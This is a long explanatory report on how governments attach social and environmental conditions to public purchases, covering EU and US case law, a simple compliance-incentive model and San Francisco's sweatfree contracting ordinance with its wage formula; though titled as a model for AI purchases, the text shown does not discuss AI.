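# Ethical and green public procurement as models for conditions on government AI purchases

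## How a government attaches a condition to what it buys

Public procurement is the buying of goods, services and works, such as pencils, hospital cleaning and bridges, by public bodies under set rules. Public authorities in the European Union spend over €2.6 trillion a year on it, of which about €600 billion falls under EU rules, according to EU Reporter's *Commission seeks views on the revision of the public procurement directives* (2025). The United Kingdom spent £296 billion in 2019/20, about a third of public sector spending, according to *From social justice to social value* by Wright, Conley and colleagues (2025).

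Most procurement rules exist to get the public a fair price and to stop officials from favouring their friends. But governments have long used their purchases to seek other things too, such as a legal wage for the people who sew uniforms or lower emissions from buses. Practitioners call this green public procurement (GPP) when the aim is environmental, and ethical or socially responsible procurement when it concerns workers and human rights.

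People have long disagreed about whether governments should attach conditions to what they buy. Economists tend to object that the practice is inefficient, and lawyers that it interferes with free competition and international economic law. The legal scholar Christopher McCrudden addresses both objections in *Buying Social Justice* (2007), a long history and legal analysis of the practice. According to Wright and colleagues' summary, he defends it partly on the grounds that governments worsen inequality when they contract out public services, and so have a duty to repair it. He also argues that equality is a public good, which the market will undersupply unless the state steps in.

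### One purchase, from need to payment

*Buying Social* (2021), the European Commission's non-binding guide for public buyers, gives the example of a public hospital that needs new staff uniforms, at an estimated value of €300,000. The hospital first works out what it needs and may talk to suppliers about what they can offer. It then publishes a notice describing the uniforms and the terms of the competition, receives bids, picks a winner, signs a contract, takes delivery and pays. A buyer can attach a condition at four points in this process.

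A condition can govern who may bid. Under EU law the hospital must turn away a firm with a final conviction for child labour or human trafficking, normally for up to five years. The hospital can also ask bidders to show that they can do the job responsibly. The Czech Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs did this when it bought garments for charities to hand out, under a strategy for socially responsible buying that it drew up in 2015. Bidders needed a system guaranteeing that the manufacturers had respected basic labour rights. They could prove this through membership of the Fair Wear Foundation, which works with clothing brands on factory conditions, or declare it themselves and name the manufacturer and place of production. The Commission reports that checking conditions after the award remained difficult.

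A technical specification is a requirement that the goods or services offered must meet for a bid to be considered. If a hospital buying uniforms specifies non-toxic dyes, it must reject any bid that offers uniforms with toxic ones, however cheap. EU law allows such a specification to protect the health of the workers who handle the dye, even if the finished uniforms look and feel the same.

An award criterion lets the hospital state a preference and have bidders compete on it. It might give marks for uniforms that carry an independent label for ethical production. A bid without the label can still win on price, so the label's effect depends on its weighting. Suppose the label earns 10 points and price earns up to 90, scored in proportion to the lowest bid. A fully labelled bid then beats the cheapest unlabelled one if it costs less than 12.5% more. In a 2013 contract, Dataport, which buys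 computers for several northern German states, gave 10% of its quality points to bidders' plans for upholding labour standards. The European Commission has proposed a regulation under which quality, including any social and environmental criteria the buyer chooses, would normally count for at least 30% of the score (*Commission proposes simpler and more strategic Public Procurement rules*). The European Parliament and the Council still have to negotiate it.

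Finally, a buyer can use a performance clause, a contract term that binds the winner while the contract runs. In the European Commission's sample clause for uniforms, the contractor promises that no violation of human rights or of the eight core conventions of the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, will occur in performing the contract. The contractor also lists all its subcontractors, and their subcontractors, in an annex, and confirms that an independent third party audits its system for tracking working conditions. The hospital can add a flow-down, which requires the main contractor to put the same condition into its subcontracts.

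Buyers do not usually score performance clauses when they compare bids, and a bidder can accept the clauses without having to do anything at that point. This is one argument for the preference in Tribus (2021), *Beyond Competition and Value for Money*, for settling such matters early, in the specification or the test of who may bid, with only a limited role for award criteria. The Commission prefers to combine several of these four methods. For the hospital, it suggests checking bidders' labour practices, giving marks for labels, and then using the contract to hold the winner to what it promised.

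### Conditions on the product and on the firm

The requirement for non-toxic dye is a product condition, which concerns the thing bought or how it was made. A supplier can meet it by running one clean production line for the hospital without changing the rest of its business. A firm-wide condition concerns how the supplier runs its whole business, including what it sells to others. In the 1980s the Greater London Council, then the capital's local government, required all its suppliers to fill in questionnaires showing that they complied with codes on race and gender equality. A paint supplier, for example, had to account for how it treated its staff in general.

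The line does not run between what a buyer can see in the product and what it cannot. Wages in the factory that sews these uniforms fall on the product side, though no inspection of a finished sleeve would reveal them. The Commission's own illustration is a buyer of apples, who may ask how the supplier produced the apples but may not require it to produce oranges as well. (EU law largely rules out firm-wide conditions, through its demand for a link to the subject matter.)

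### Three routes to changed conduct

A condition can work by selecting suppliers that already meet it. If a hospital requires uniforms made with safe dyes, and some clothing firms already use them, the hospital buys from those firms and no factory has to change what it does. The hospital gets uniforms made with safe dyes, but the firms that lost the contract may go on selling the same clothes to other customers.

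A government can also require the winning supplier to improve during the contract. The Belgian city of Ghent took this approach after studying the market for workwear and finding that suppliers were not ready to meet the standards it wanted. Insisting on full compliance from the start might have left it with few bidders or none. The city divided the purchase into five lots with different levels of ambition and used contract clauses to commit the winners to improving over time.

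The widest effect is spillover, a change in the supplier's other business or in other firms. A factory that installs ventilation for a public order also has it when filling other customers' orders. Rivals may copy the winner to compete next time. Tribus sees spillover as part of the purpose, arguing that the state should want to change how its contractors behave in all their business, and even how companies that never sell to government behave. Spillover is also by far the hardest effect to observe, because the public buyer has no contract with those other firms and no right to inspect them.

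### The supplier's choice

A promise to comply is worth something only if the supplier has a reason to keep it. A simple model helps here. Treat the supplier as a firm that counts only money, and let

- V be its profit on the contract, before any cost of complying,
- C the cost of complying,
- p the chance that somebody finds a breach, and
- L the loss to the firm if they do.

A firm that has won the contract earns V − C if it complies and V − pL on average if it breaches, so it complies when C is less than pL. Because it expects to take the cheaper course, it bids only if V exceeds the smaller of C and pL. Amann, Roehrich and colleagues (2014), in *Driving Sustainable Supply Chain Management in the Public Sector*, use a similar idea from organisation theory, that a supplier takes part only if the inducement at least equals the contribution the buyer wants from it.

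Let V be $80,000 and L $200,000, and vary the other two.

| C | p | pL | Profit if it complies | Average profit if it breaches | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 5% | $10,000 | $50,000 | $70,000 | Bids and breaches |
| $30,000 | 20% | $40,000 | $50,000 | $40,000 | Bids and complies |
| $100,000 | 60% | $120,000 | −$20,000 | −$40,000 | Does not bid |

The firm with costs of $30,000 does better by complying once the chance of discovery exceeds 15%. If a buyer can achieve only a 5% chance, it would have to raise the firm's loss from discovery above $600,000 to make complying the better choice, which is far more than the contract is worth to the firm.

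The firm with costs of $100,000 stays away because the checking is good. If the chance of discovery falls to 30%, its expected loss from a breach is $60,000, and it will bid with no intention of complying. Weak checking brings in firms that good checking would have kept out. It also hurts honest firms. Suppose two firms have the same production costs and face the $30,000 condition with a 5% chance of discovery. The honest firm must recover $30,000 in its price and the dishonest one only $10,000, so the dishonest firm can underbid by up to $20,000. Tribus warns that without control and enforcement, firms that make empty promises win over more honest and possibly better offers.

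L is also easy to overestimate, because a buyer with the right to end a contract may instead let the supplier fix the breach. Oslo's city administration twice warned suppliers that it might terminate their contracts over breaches in their supply chains. Both took corrective measures that satisfied the city, and it had never ended a contract solely on such grounds, according to the European Commission's account. That may well have been the best outcome for the workers. But if the worst a firm faces is having to comply late, waiting to be caught is always cheaper, since p times C is less than C.

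A longer contract can also make it worthwhile for a firm to bid and comply. Suppose the third firm's $100,000 is a one-off expense, such as new equipment, and the contract runs for two years at $80,000 a year. V is now $160,000, and with p and L unchanged, the firm bids and complies. The Commission likewise cautions that contracts of a year or less leave suppliers little room to invest in social outcomes.

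A small customer can ask for a great deal on its own order, but it has little power to impose firm-wide conditions. If a city's order is 2% of what a firm makes and earns the firm $80,000 in profit, the firm could spend $30,000 to comply on that order and still come out ahead. At the same rate, complying across the whole business might cost $1.5 million, far more than the contract earns.

The model leaves out reputation, future contracts and moral motives. A clothing brand may fear a newspaper story more than any penalty. A firm that depends on public contracts risks being excluded from later ones, and EU buyers may exclude a firm for up to three years for serious failings on an earlier contract. A larger L could account for reputation and future contracts, though nobody knows how much larger it should be. Moral motives fit less well, because some owners would not use toxic dyes even if they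 were sure they wouldn't be caught.

Firms sometimes comply with a condition only in part. The Belgian region of Wallonia uses clauses in public works contracts to require firms to train unemployed people or subcontract to social enterprises. In a set of 129 contracts with such clauses, firms complied fully in 78%, partly in 9% and not at all in 13%. These figures alone cannot show whether the firms that complied fully did so from fear of a penalty, from goodwill, or because they would have taken on trainees anyway.

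### Early history

Governments have attached conditions to what they buy since the nineteenth century. McCrudden (2004), in *Using public procurement to achieve social outcomes*, calls this practice "linkage" and finds that it was popular then in Europe and North America, particularly for dealing with labour standards and unemployment.

Some accounts start with an 1840 order by the American president Martin Van Buren, which Policy@Manchester (2020) describes as setting a ten-hour day for people working under certain government contracts. But Van Buren's *Executive Order* of 31 March 1840 applies the ten-hour system to labourers and mechanics "employed on the public works" under the immediate authority of the president and the departments, and does not mention contractors. It reads more like a rule for the government's own sites than a condition on suppliers.

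Britain's fair-wage rules are a clearer case because they concerned the employees of government contractors. By 1909 Parliament was debating a resolution requiring contractors to pay prevailing wages. One member objected that unless the state could impose similar conditions on foreign competitors, the result would be "hardship amongst English contractors and unemployment amongst English working men". Dunoff (2009), in *Linking International Markets and Global Justice*, a review of McCrudden's book, sees in this objection the modern worry that strict rules at home handicap domestic firms. In the twentieth century governments also used contracts to provide work for disabled ex-servicemen and, later, other disabled workers.

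Governments began early on to attach conditions to their purchases to protect home industry. Since 1844, United States laws have required some federal agencies to buy domestic goods. Congress passed the Buy American Act of 1933 partly out of fear that a German firm would win the contract for the Hoover Dam power plant, and partly to retaliate against Britain, which had required British materials in Treasury-financed construction since 1920.

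It is harder to say what these early rules achieved. Dunoff complains that McCrudden concentrates almost entirely on legal rules and gives no sustained attention to the practical effects of international procurement policy.

In the 1960s the US government began requiring its contractors to set targets for employing ethnic minorities, a practice known as contract compliance. About one in five British local authorities, most of them Labour-controlled, adopted formal policies of this kind in the 1980s, against the wishes of Margaret Thatcher's Conservative government. The current British approach, under the Public Services (Social Value) Act 2012, is looser. The Act requires English and Welsh councils to consider how their spending decisions affect the local economy, society and environment, but it does not define social value. Wright and colleagues think this dilutes the earlier policy, which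 explicitly aimed to reduce race and gender inequality.

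## What the law lets a public buyer demand

A private customer who dislikes how a company treats its workers can stop buying from it without giving a reason. Governments have less freedom because their orders are often large enough that refusing to buy can punish a company, and the power to punish may belong to another authority. American courts ask whether a state is buying something or using its purchases to regulate, while European courts ask whether a condition concerns what the government is buying.

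### When an American state stops being a customer

In the United States the problem mostly arises when a state sets a condition on a matter that Congress has already dealt with. Federal law overrides, or "pre-empts", conflicting state law. But a state acting only as a customer is not making law, so there may be nothing to override.

Wisconsin tried to rely on this in the 1980s. It kept a list of firms that had broken the National Labor Relations Act, the federal law on unions and collective bargaining, in three separate cases within five years. The state barred its purchasing agents from buying from a firm for the three years it stayed on the list, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Wisconsin v. Gould* (1986). Wisconsin listed Gould Inc., an Illinois manufacturer, in 1982 after courts had enforced four labour orders against its divisions. None of those divisions was in Wisconsin,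 and Gould no longer owned any of them.

The Court held unanimously that federal law pre-empted the ban, even though Wisconsin was trying to support that law. Congress had put a single agency, the National Labor Relations Board, in charge of remedies for breaches of the Act, and Wisconsin had added its own penalty. The National Labor Relations Board (1985) had argued in a brief that the ban was meant as a penalty and worked as one. Wisconsin answered that it was only deciding how to spend its own money. The justices thought this made no practical difference, because Wisconsin's statute was evidently meant to deter labour violations, and they called the scheme "tantamount to regulation".

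The U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Boston Harbor* (1993). A federal court had ordered the Massachusetts Water Resources Authority to clean up the harbour, a job expected to take ten years and cost $6.1 billion. A strike could have disrupted the schedule, so the authority's project manager, Kaiser, negotiated an agreement with the building unions. According to the Court, the agreement recognised the unions' council as the only bargaining agent for craft workers, set out how to settle disputes and required workers to join a union. In return, the unions promised not to strike. The authority then made every contractor accept the agreement as a condition of winning work, and an association of mostly non-union builders sued.

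The Court unanimously upheld the condition. The authority owned the plant it was building and wanted it finished on time, and private developers made such agreements too. The condition also applied only to that project, so a contractor that signed the agreement could run its other sites without a union.

Together, the two cases show why a state counts as a regulator when it punishes conduct unrelated to its contract. Gould's past labour violations had no bearing on the quality of its products, so the state could not explain the ban as a way of getting better value. The remaining explanation was that the state, like a regulator, wanted to change how employers behave in general. In *Cardinal Towing v. City of Bedford* (1999), a federal appeals court turned the contrast between the cases into two questions: whether the condition serves the government's own interest in efficient procurement,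 and whether it is narrow enough to rule out a broader policy aim.

The Court held in *Gould* that states have a different role from private parties, though it accepted that a private buyer might be free to do what Wisconsin did. This is a legal judgement about who should hold power, so showing that private customers also boycott companies on moral grounds would not settle whether a state may do so. The ruling also puts openly ethical conditions at a disadvantage, since a state is legally safer if it can describe the same demand as a way to avoid delays.

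Federal law can override a state's spending condition even when the condition covers only the state's own money. California barred employers from using state grants and programme funds to promote or deter union organising, but did not restrict how they spent their other money. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chamber of Commerce of United States v. Brown* (2008), the majority held that federal labour law pre-empted the rules because Congress had meant to leave that area to free debate between employers and unions. California was not protecting any particular project, and its record-keeping demands and the threat of lawsuits pressured employers to stay silent altogether.

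*Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000) concerned foreign policy. In 1996 Massachusetts restricted its agencies' purchases from companies that did business in Burma, then under military rule. An agency could generally buy from a company on the state's list of such businesses only if every comparable bid from an unlisted company was more than 10% higher. Three months later Congress passed its own, milder sanctions on Burma, which the president could tighten or lift. An association of exporting companies, with 34 members on the state's list, challenged the Massachusetts law.

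The Court struck the law down without dissent. Congress had given the president economic pressures to use in bargaining with the Burmese government, and Massachusetts was applying pressure that he could not withdraw. The state law also covered companies and kinds of business that Congress had chosen to leave alone. It did seem to change conduct, since three of the association's members withdrew from Burma after it passed. But a more effective state boycott interferes more with a federal policy of calibrated pressure. The justices based their decision on the conflict with the federal statute and did not decide whether Massachusetts could have kept its law if Congress had done nothing.

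States have more room to set conditions when no federal statute prevents it. In *White v. Massachusetts Council of Construction Employers* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court let Boston require that city residents make up half the workforce on building projects the city paid for. A year later, *South-Central Timber v. Wunnicke* dealt with Alaska's practice of selling state timber only to buyers who would process it in Alaska. Four justices concluded that the state could choose its buyers but could not use the sale to control what those buyers did with the logs afterwards.

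The federal government does not face pre-emption in the same way, since Congress can write whatever buying conditions the Constitution permits. A president acting without Congress is more open to a pre-emption challenge. In 1996 a federal appeals court relied on *Gould* to strike down President Clinton's order against contracting with firms that permanently replaced strikers. In 2002 the same court upheld President George W. Bush's order barring federal agencies from requiring or forbidding union agreements like Boston's on construction projects. The court accepted that the government was managing its own building work.

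### The EU's link to the subject matter

EU law has no equivalent inquiry into motive, so a public buyer may openly pursue a social or environmental aim, provided that its condition is linked to the subject matter of the contract. The condition must concern what the government is buying, not the supplier's general policies. Directive 2014/24/EU, which governs most public contracts above certain values, defines this link in Article 67. An award criterion qualifies if it relates in any respect to the works, goods or services under the contract, at any stage of their life cycle. That includes how they were produced or traded, even if the process leaves no trace in the finished product. Article 70 applies the same definition to performance clauses.

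Recital 97, part of the directive's explanatory preamble, says the link prevents buyers from requiring bidders to have a particular corporate policy on social or environmental responsibility, because such a policy does not characterise the specific process behind the purchase. Buyers therefore have wide scope to set conditions on the supply chain of the product they are buying, but little scope to set them on anything else the firm does. The EU Court of Justice developed this definition of the link over more than a decade.

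In *Concordia Bus* (2002), Helsinki gave extra points in a tender for a bus route to vehicles with low nitrogen oxide emissions and low noise. The city's own bus company won. Concordia, a competitor, complained that the points favoured the winner, which was one of very few firms with gas-powered buses. The Court allowed the criteria even though cleaner air brings the buyer no direct economic gain. It required them to be linked to the subject matter of the contract, to appear in the tender documents, to respect equal treatment and not to give the buyer unlimited discretion. It also held that the criteria were not discriminatory merely because few firms could earn the points.

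Austrian authorities went further the next year in *EVN Wienstrom*, giving 45% of the marks for renewable energy in a tender to supply electricity to federal offices in Carinthia. The Court did not object to that weight. But the authorities awarded those marks for the amount of renewable electricity a bidder could supply beyond the 22.5 gigawatt-hours a year that the offices were expected to use. A company selling 3,000 gigawatt-hours of renewable power to other customers would outscore one selling 100, though either could meet the offices' entire needs. The Court held that this surplus had no link to the contract and that rewarding it gave large producers an unjustified advantage. It also held that a criterion is unlawful if the buyer cannot check bidders' claims, as was the case here.

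The Dutch coffee case, *Commission v Netherlands* (2012), extended the required link between award criteria and the contract to cover how goods are grown and traded. The province of North Holland's tender for coffee machines, coffee and tea referred to Max Havelaar, a fair-trade label, and EKO, an organic one. The Court accepted that a buyer may give marks for coffee traded on fair terms, although fair trade does not change how it tastes. The province's mistake was to name the labels without spelling out the standards behind them or accepting other proof. The Court also rejected a requirement that bidders show they bought sustainably and ran their business in a socially responsible way, partly because bidders could not tell exactly what they had to prove.

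In *RegioPost* (2015), the German town of Landau made bidders for a postal contract promise at least €8.70 an hour to the staff carrying it out, as regional law required. RegioPost refused and the town excluded it. The Court allowed this, even though the wage applied only to public contracts and Germany then had no general minimum wage. But a buyer cannot always impose its local wage on work done abroad. In *Bundesdruckerei* (2014), the Court stopped Dortmund from applying a German wage to the workers of a subcontractor that would do the whole job in Poland, where living costs were lower.

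In all these cases a buyer could influence how what it bought was produced, sometimes thousands of miles away, but it could not award a bidder points for what the firm did for other customers.

### The WTO agreement

The World Trade Organization's Government Procurement Agreement also binds its members, which include the United States, the EU, the United Kingdom and Japan. Each member lists the public bodies whose contracts it will open to foreign bidders and the contract values above which the rules apply. For those purchases, it must treat suppliers and goods from other members no less favourably than its own, which is why the United States waives the Buy American Act for covered purchases from other members. It also may not demand "offsets", such as a promise to invest locally in return for a contract.

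A condition can breach the agreement without mentioning nationality. Technical specifications must not create unnecessary obstacles to trade, although they may describe production methods and promote environmental protection. Buyers may set only those conditions for bidding that are essential to establish that a supplier can do the job, though they may also exclude firms for matters such as serious crimes or professional misconduct. The agreement expressly allows buyers to evaluate bids on environmental characteristics but does not expressly allow the same for labour standards, so the legal basis for scoring bids on labour standards is less certain.

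The exceptions are broad on paper. A member may depart from the rules to protect its essential security interests when it buys arms or makes purchases indispensable for national security or defence. It may also adopt measures necessary to protect public morals, order or safety, or the life and health of humans, animals or plants, as well as measures relating to goods made by disabled people, charities or prisoners. These measures must not discriminate arbitrarily or hide a restriction on trade. Members also exclude some purchases when they list what the agreement will cover. The United States kept its set-asides for small and minority-owned businesses outside the agreement, and its list covers 37 states but no cities.

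The EU and Japan challenged the Massachusetts law on Burma under the agreement. They argued that doing business in Burma had nothing to do with a firm's ability to perform a contract, and that the state was awarding contracts on political grounds. The WTO set up a panel in 1998, but the complainants suspended the case while American courts considered the law, and the panel's authority lapsed. No WTO ruling therefore settles how far a member may go in refusing to buy from a firm because of its business elsewhere.

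### Does the EU rule deserve its defenders?

The link rule prevents some favouritism, as its defenders say, but not all of it. Without the rule, officials could give marks for being a good company in general, and so reward whichever virtue the local firm happened to have, such as sponsoring the town's football club. But Helsinki's bus criteria were linked to the contract and still helped the city's own company. Advance publication, precise wording and proof that outsiders can check would restrain a biased official whether or not the condition concerned the product.

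They also say that the rule keeps bids comparable. A buyer can compare two offers of 20,000 shirts on price and on how each firm will make them, but comparing everything a multinational and a small workshop do is much harder. In *EVN Wienstrom*, such a comparison gave large producers an advantage. The authorities could have avoided this by scoring the share of each company's electricity that came from renewable sources, so the problem was partly their choice of measure.

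A better defence of the rule is that it protects suppliers from contradictory demands. The EU has around 250,000 public buyers. If each could prescribe how a supplier runs its whole business, a firm selling to hundreds of them might face hundreds of different policies, some of them incompatible. Small suppliers would find this hardest. A common standard set by law would solve the problem, but the legislature would then decide what to ask of firms, rather than individual buyers.

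Critics answer that the harm may lie in the part of the business on which the buyer cannot set conditions. Some policies, such as how a company promotes women to its board, are not tied to any particular product. Tribus's case for changing how contractors behave in all their business conflicts directly with recital 97. Giosa (2026) proposes bringing environmental due diligence into procurement and using companies' sustainability reports both to select bidders and as contract conditions. Such reports usually cover a whole company, so a buyer would have to use only the parts relevant to its contract, or the law would have to change.

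EU law is less consistent on this point than recital 97 suggests. When a buyer excludes a firm for a trafficking conviction or a serious breach of labour law, the offence need not relate to the contract. An excluded firm can regain access by paying compensation, cooperating with investigators and changing how it is organised. So EU law lets a buyer consider a firm's general conduct, but mostly after something has gone wrong. A firm with terrible practices and no record of a violation is much harder to exclude. This seems to be the weakest point of the current rules, because firms that hide abuses well are the least likely to have a record.

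### The revision of the directives

The Public Procurement Act, a regulation the European Commission proposed on 9 September 2026, would replace the three existing procurement directives and apply directly in every member state. It keeps the requirement of a link to the contract's subject matter. According to the Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Public Procurement Act*, the proposal specifies that working conditions affecting the people who carry out a public contract count as linked to its subject matter, so buyers could reward good conditions for those workers with less legal risk. For labour-intensive contracts, the normal minimum weight for quality would be 50% instead of 30%.

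McCann FitzGerald's *Proposed EU Public Procurement Regulation* reported that an earlier draft, leaked in July, accepted indirect as well as direct links, and read this as removing any remaining doubt about supply-chain criteria. Clifford Chance's *EU Public Procurement Reform* (2026) warned that the leaked text was an internal working document and could change significantly. Even the leaked wording would do more to confirm what the Court allowed in the coffee case than to allow firm-wide conditions.

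The reform would use exclusion to cover more of a firm's general conduct. A draft of the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* describes a new mandatory ground for excluding companies with final criminal judgments against them for illegal activities linked to deforestation.

The reform may narrow what buyers can do on one point. The EU's 2024 directive on corporate due diligence requires large companies to look for human-rights and environmental harm in their operations and supply chains. Its Article 31 lets buyers count compliance with those duties as an award criterion, which comes close to scoring a firm-wide policy. The proposal would replace that article. The Fair Trade Advocacy Office's *EU Public Procurement Act takes a step toward fairness* (2026) welcomes that the proposal explicitly names human rights in supply chains as an aim buyers may pursue, but objects that the new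 provision rests on a narrower basis. The organisation also welcomes that the proposal recognises fair trade by name, though again only when linked to the contract.

Other campaigners care less about the link than about whether buyers will use social criteria. In the Fair Trade Advocacy Office's *NGOs, trade unions, social economy organisations and progressive businesses welcome progress* (2026), a coalition complains that these criteria would remain optional and would compete with staff qualifications, innovation and a preference for European goods for the same share of the marks. By contrast, *Nu avgörs om EU:s upphandlingsreform blir verklighet*, from the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv, warns that new exceptions and detailed rules could undo the promised simplification.

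National ministers debated the proposal on 3 December 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Competitiveness Council (Internal market and industry)* (2026). Jones Day's *Commission Proposes EU Public Procurement Act* describes adoption before late 2027 as unlikely. Until the proposal becomes law, the 2014 directives apply.

### Two promises about a shirt

Suppose a city wants 20,000 shirts from a company that makes a million a year. The city could ask the company to promise that those shirts were made without forced labour, or that the company uses no forced labour anywhere.

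A European city can demand the first promise. It concerns growing the cotton, weaving the cloth and sewing the shirts, so it falls within Article 67, and the city can put it in a specification or a performance clause. The city should say what evidence it will accept, such as records that trace the cotton to a farm and audits of the mills. The second promise also covers the 980,000 shirts that the company sells to others, so under *EVN Wienstrom* and recital 97 the city may not give marks for it or write it into the contract.

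In the United States, a city that asks for the first promise can say it is choosing what to buy. The second looks more like Wisconsin's list, since it makes the city's business depend on conduct outside the contract. To show that the demand is illegal, a challenger would still need to identify a federal statute or constitutional rule that it conflicts with.

The two promises may also have very different effects. Suppose that the city's order is 2% of the company's output, that 30% of the company's cotton already comes from farms and mills free of forced labour, and that its other customers don't ask for such cotton. The company can keep the first promise by making the city's shirts from that cotton, without changing its orders to suppliers. It could do this for fifteen cities of the same size before it had to buy more cotton free of forced labour. To keep the second promise, it would have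 to remove forced labour from the other 70% of its supply at once, and it might well prefer to lose the city's order.

Checking the second promise in full means inspecting every mill the company uses, including those that never handle the city's order. But a breach of it can be easier to prove, because finding forced labour at any one of those mills is enough. To prove a breach of the first promise, an investigator must also show that the mill's cloth went into the city's shirts.

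## How a sweatshop-free ordinance works

A sweatfree ordinance is a local law that bars a city from buying goods, usually clothing, made in sweatshops. San Francisco adopted one in September 2005. It is a product condition, so it covers the workers who make the city's uniforms but not those who make the same supplier's clothes for other customers.

The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Sweatfree Contracting Ordinance* (2005) begins by describing the city as a "market participant" and justifies the law by the city's interests as a buyer. It argues that better working conditions lead to better goods and fewer disruptions, and that contractors that use sweatshops can underbid responsible ones. The drafters presumably had *Gould* and *Boston Harbor* in mind.

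### The original clauses

The city rewrote the ordinance in 2025. The original, with amendments from 2007 and 2010, was stricter. It applied to goods contracts worth more than $25,000 and lasting more than three months. Its text covered all goods, but the city was to enforce it only for clothing at first, and added textiles such as sheets and towels in 2010.

The ordinance defined sweatshop labour as work under conditions that "seriously or repeatedly" violated local laws, such as those on wages, safety, discrimination, union rights and fire codes. Forced labour, foreign convict labour and abusive child labour also counted. A single late wage payment would probably not have made a factory a sweatshop under this definition. But another clause required contractors to comply with all labour standards binding on the country of production, so the late payment could still breach the contract.

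The ordinance took some of its rules from local law, but local law can be weak, so it added others. Employers could not make workers take pregnancy tests or use contraceptives. Overtime beyond 48 hours a week had to be voluntary, unless local law and a union agreement both allowed employers to require it. The ordinance also set a minimum wage.

Before work began, a contractor had to give the city the name and address of every subcontractor and the address of every factory, and city officials had to post the list online. A union organiser in Honduras could therefore find out that a local factory was sewing for San Francisco, and complain to the city if the factory mistreated its workers. Publishing the list makes breaches more likely to be discovered, at almost no cost to the buyer.

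Contractors and subcontractors also had to keep each worker's pay and time records for three years after the contract ended. The city could demand weekly payrolls with a signed statement that they were complete and correct. Once a year it could ask for a written assurance of compliance under penalty of perjury.

The ordinance's conditions applied unusually far down the supply chain. They covered all of the main contractor's subcontracts. Below that level, they exempted only subcontracts worth less than $25,000 or 10% of the subcontract above, whichever was lower. If a sewing factory with a $100,000 subcontract paid another workshop $15,000 to attach collars, the workshop had to comply, because the cut-off was $10,000. A contractor could not avoid the conditions by splitting the work into smaller pieces, and it was responsible for its subcontractors' breaches.

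The city had to hire an independent non-profit organisation to help monitor compliance until its own staff could do so adequately. The monitor could randomly inspect any worksite and had access to any worker or required record. Access to workers matters because a factory can falsify its payroll.

The right to inspect does not ensure that inspections happen often. The City and County of San Francisco's web page on the law, *Sweatfree Contracting Ordinance*, lists 12 reports by the Worker Rights Consortium, a labour-rights monitoring organisation. The reports date from 2010 to 2025, with none between June 2013 and April 2019, and cover 11 factories in seven countries. The monitor may have made other visits that the page does not list, but 12 reports in 15 years suggest that many factories could go uninspected for the length of a contract.

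Any failure to comply was a material breach. The city could then claim liquidated damages, which are set in advance by the contract. These were $1,000 or 20% of the value of the goods made in violation, whichever was greater. If $60,000 of a $400,000 order came from a factory that broke the rules, the contractor would owe $12,000. If only $4,000 of the order did, it would owe $1,000, because 20% would be $800. The city could deduct the damages from anything it owed the contractor, even under another contract.

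The expected cost of these damages is small unless discovery is likely. With a 10% chance of discovery, it is 2% of the value of the goods. If damages were the only penalty, a supplier would save money by cheating whenever compliance cost more than that. The city could also withhold payment, terminate the contract or begin debarment, which excludes a company from public contracts for a period. But the ordinance left the choice of remedy to officials, so a supplier could reasonably expect a penalty below the maximum.

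### The wage floor

The minimum wage starts from the US government's poverty guideline for a family of three. Dividing it by 2,080, the number of hours in a year of 40-hour weeks, gives the base wage. The employer must then pay 20% more, as wages, health benefits or retirement benefits.

The 2026 rates use a guideline of $27,320, so the base wage is $27,320 ÷ 2,080 = $13.13 an hour, and adding 20% gives $15.76. Both figures match the City and County of San Francisco's *Sweatfree Contracting Ordinance (L.E.C. Article 151) 2026 Domestic Wage Rates Per Hour* (2026). The formula also reproduces the rates in the city's *Sweatfree Contracting Ordinance (L.E.C. Article 151) 2024 Domestic Wage Rates Per Hour* (2024), where a guideline of $25,820 gives a base wage of $12.41 and a total of $14.90.

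For other countries, the city scales the wage by national income per head at purchasing-power parity (PPP), a measure that adjusts for differences in prices:

base wage abroad = US base wage × (country's income per head ÷ US income per head)

Income per head in Bangladesh is $10,060 on this measure, or 11.7% of the US figure of $85,980. The base wage there is therefore 11.7% of $13.13, or $1.54, and the extra 20% brings the total to $1.84.

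| Country | Income per head (PPP) | Share of US income | Base wage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $85,980 | 100% | $13.13 | $15.76 |
| Dominican Republic | $26,050 | 30.3% | $3.98 | $4.78 |
| Vietnam | $15,850 | 18.4% | $2.42 | $2.91 |
| Bangladesh | $10,060 | 11.7% | $1.54 | $1.84 |
| Haiti | $3,190 | 3.7% | $0.49 | $0.58 |

The formula is simple, uses public data and leaves officials little room to bargain. But it tracks national income per head rather than workers' needs. The floor is about eight times higher in the Dominican Republic than in Haiti, although the two countries share an island. The floor can also fall in a crisis. For the West Bank and Gaza, it dropped from $1.56 in the 2024 table to $0.85 in the 2026 table because measured income per head had collapsed.

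Using PPP makes the foreign wage floors more demanding than they look. In the United States, a year at the base wage is about 32% of national income per head. The same is true in Bangladesh if income is measured in PPP dollars, but a factory there pays its workers in taka. Because prices in Bangladesh are low, income per head is much smaller at the market exchange rate than at PPP. If the factory converts $1.54 into taka at the market rate, the wage is far more than 32% of local income per head. That may be good for the workers who get it, but it also makes it more likely that no bidder can comply.

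### When no bid complied

The ordinance allowed the city to waive a condition if no qualified bidder would comply and the goods were essential. A waiver alone gives bidders no reason to comply in part, since it treats a firm that meets nine of ten requirements like one that meets none. In November 2007 the city added a rule that if no bid complied fully, the director of the Office of Contract Administration could award the contract to the bidder that complied most, even if another was cheaper.

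When no bid complied fully, the winning price could not exceed the lowest bid by more than 15%. If the lowest bid was $1,000,000, for example, the most compliant bidder could win with a price of up to $1,150,000. The director could also reject all the bids and start again. The ordinance set no such limit on the price of a fully compliant bid.

After a public hearing, the director had to draw up standards for judging which bidder complied most. The standards had to cover how many requirements a bidder missed, by how much, and how hard those requirements were for firms in general to meet. They also had to reflect the city's need for information, so a bidder that disclosed its factories but paid slightly too little might beat one that disclosed nothing.

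A contract under this rule could last at most two years, or three if the supplier had reached a higher level of compliance at least six months before the end. It had to include a compliance plan listing the supplier's shortcomings and a timetable for improvement. The director had to terminate the contract if the supplier was not making a good-faith effort.

Like Ghent's contracts for workwear, this arrangement lets the government buy from suppliers that do not yet fully comply, on the expectation that they will improve. Its weakness is that a bidder with poor compliance can win if its rivals are slightly worse, and improvement then depends on whether officials enforce the plan.

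### The text in force since 2026

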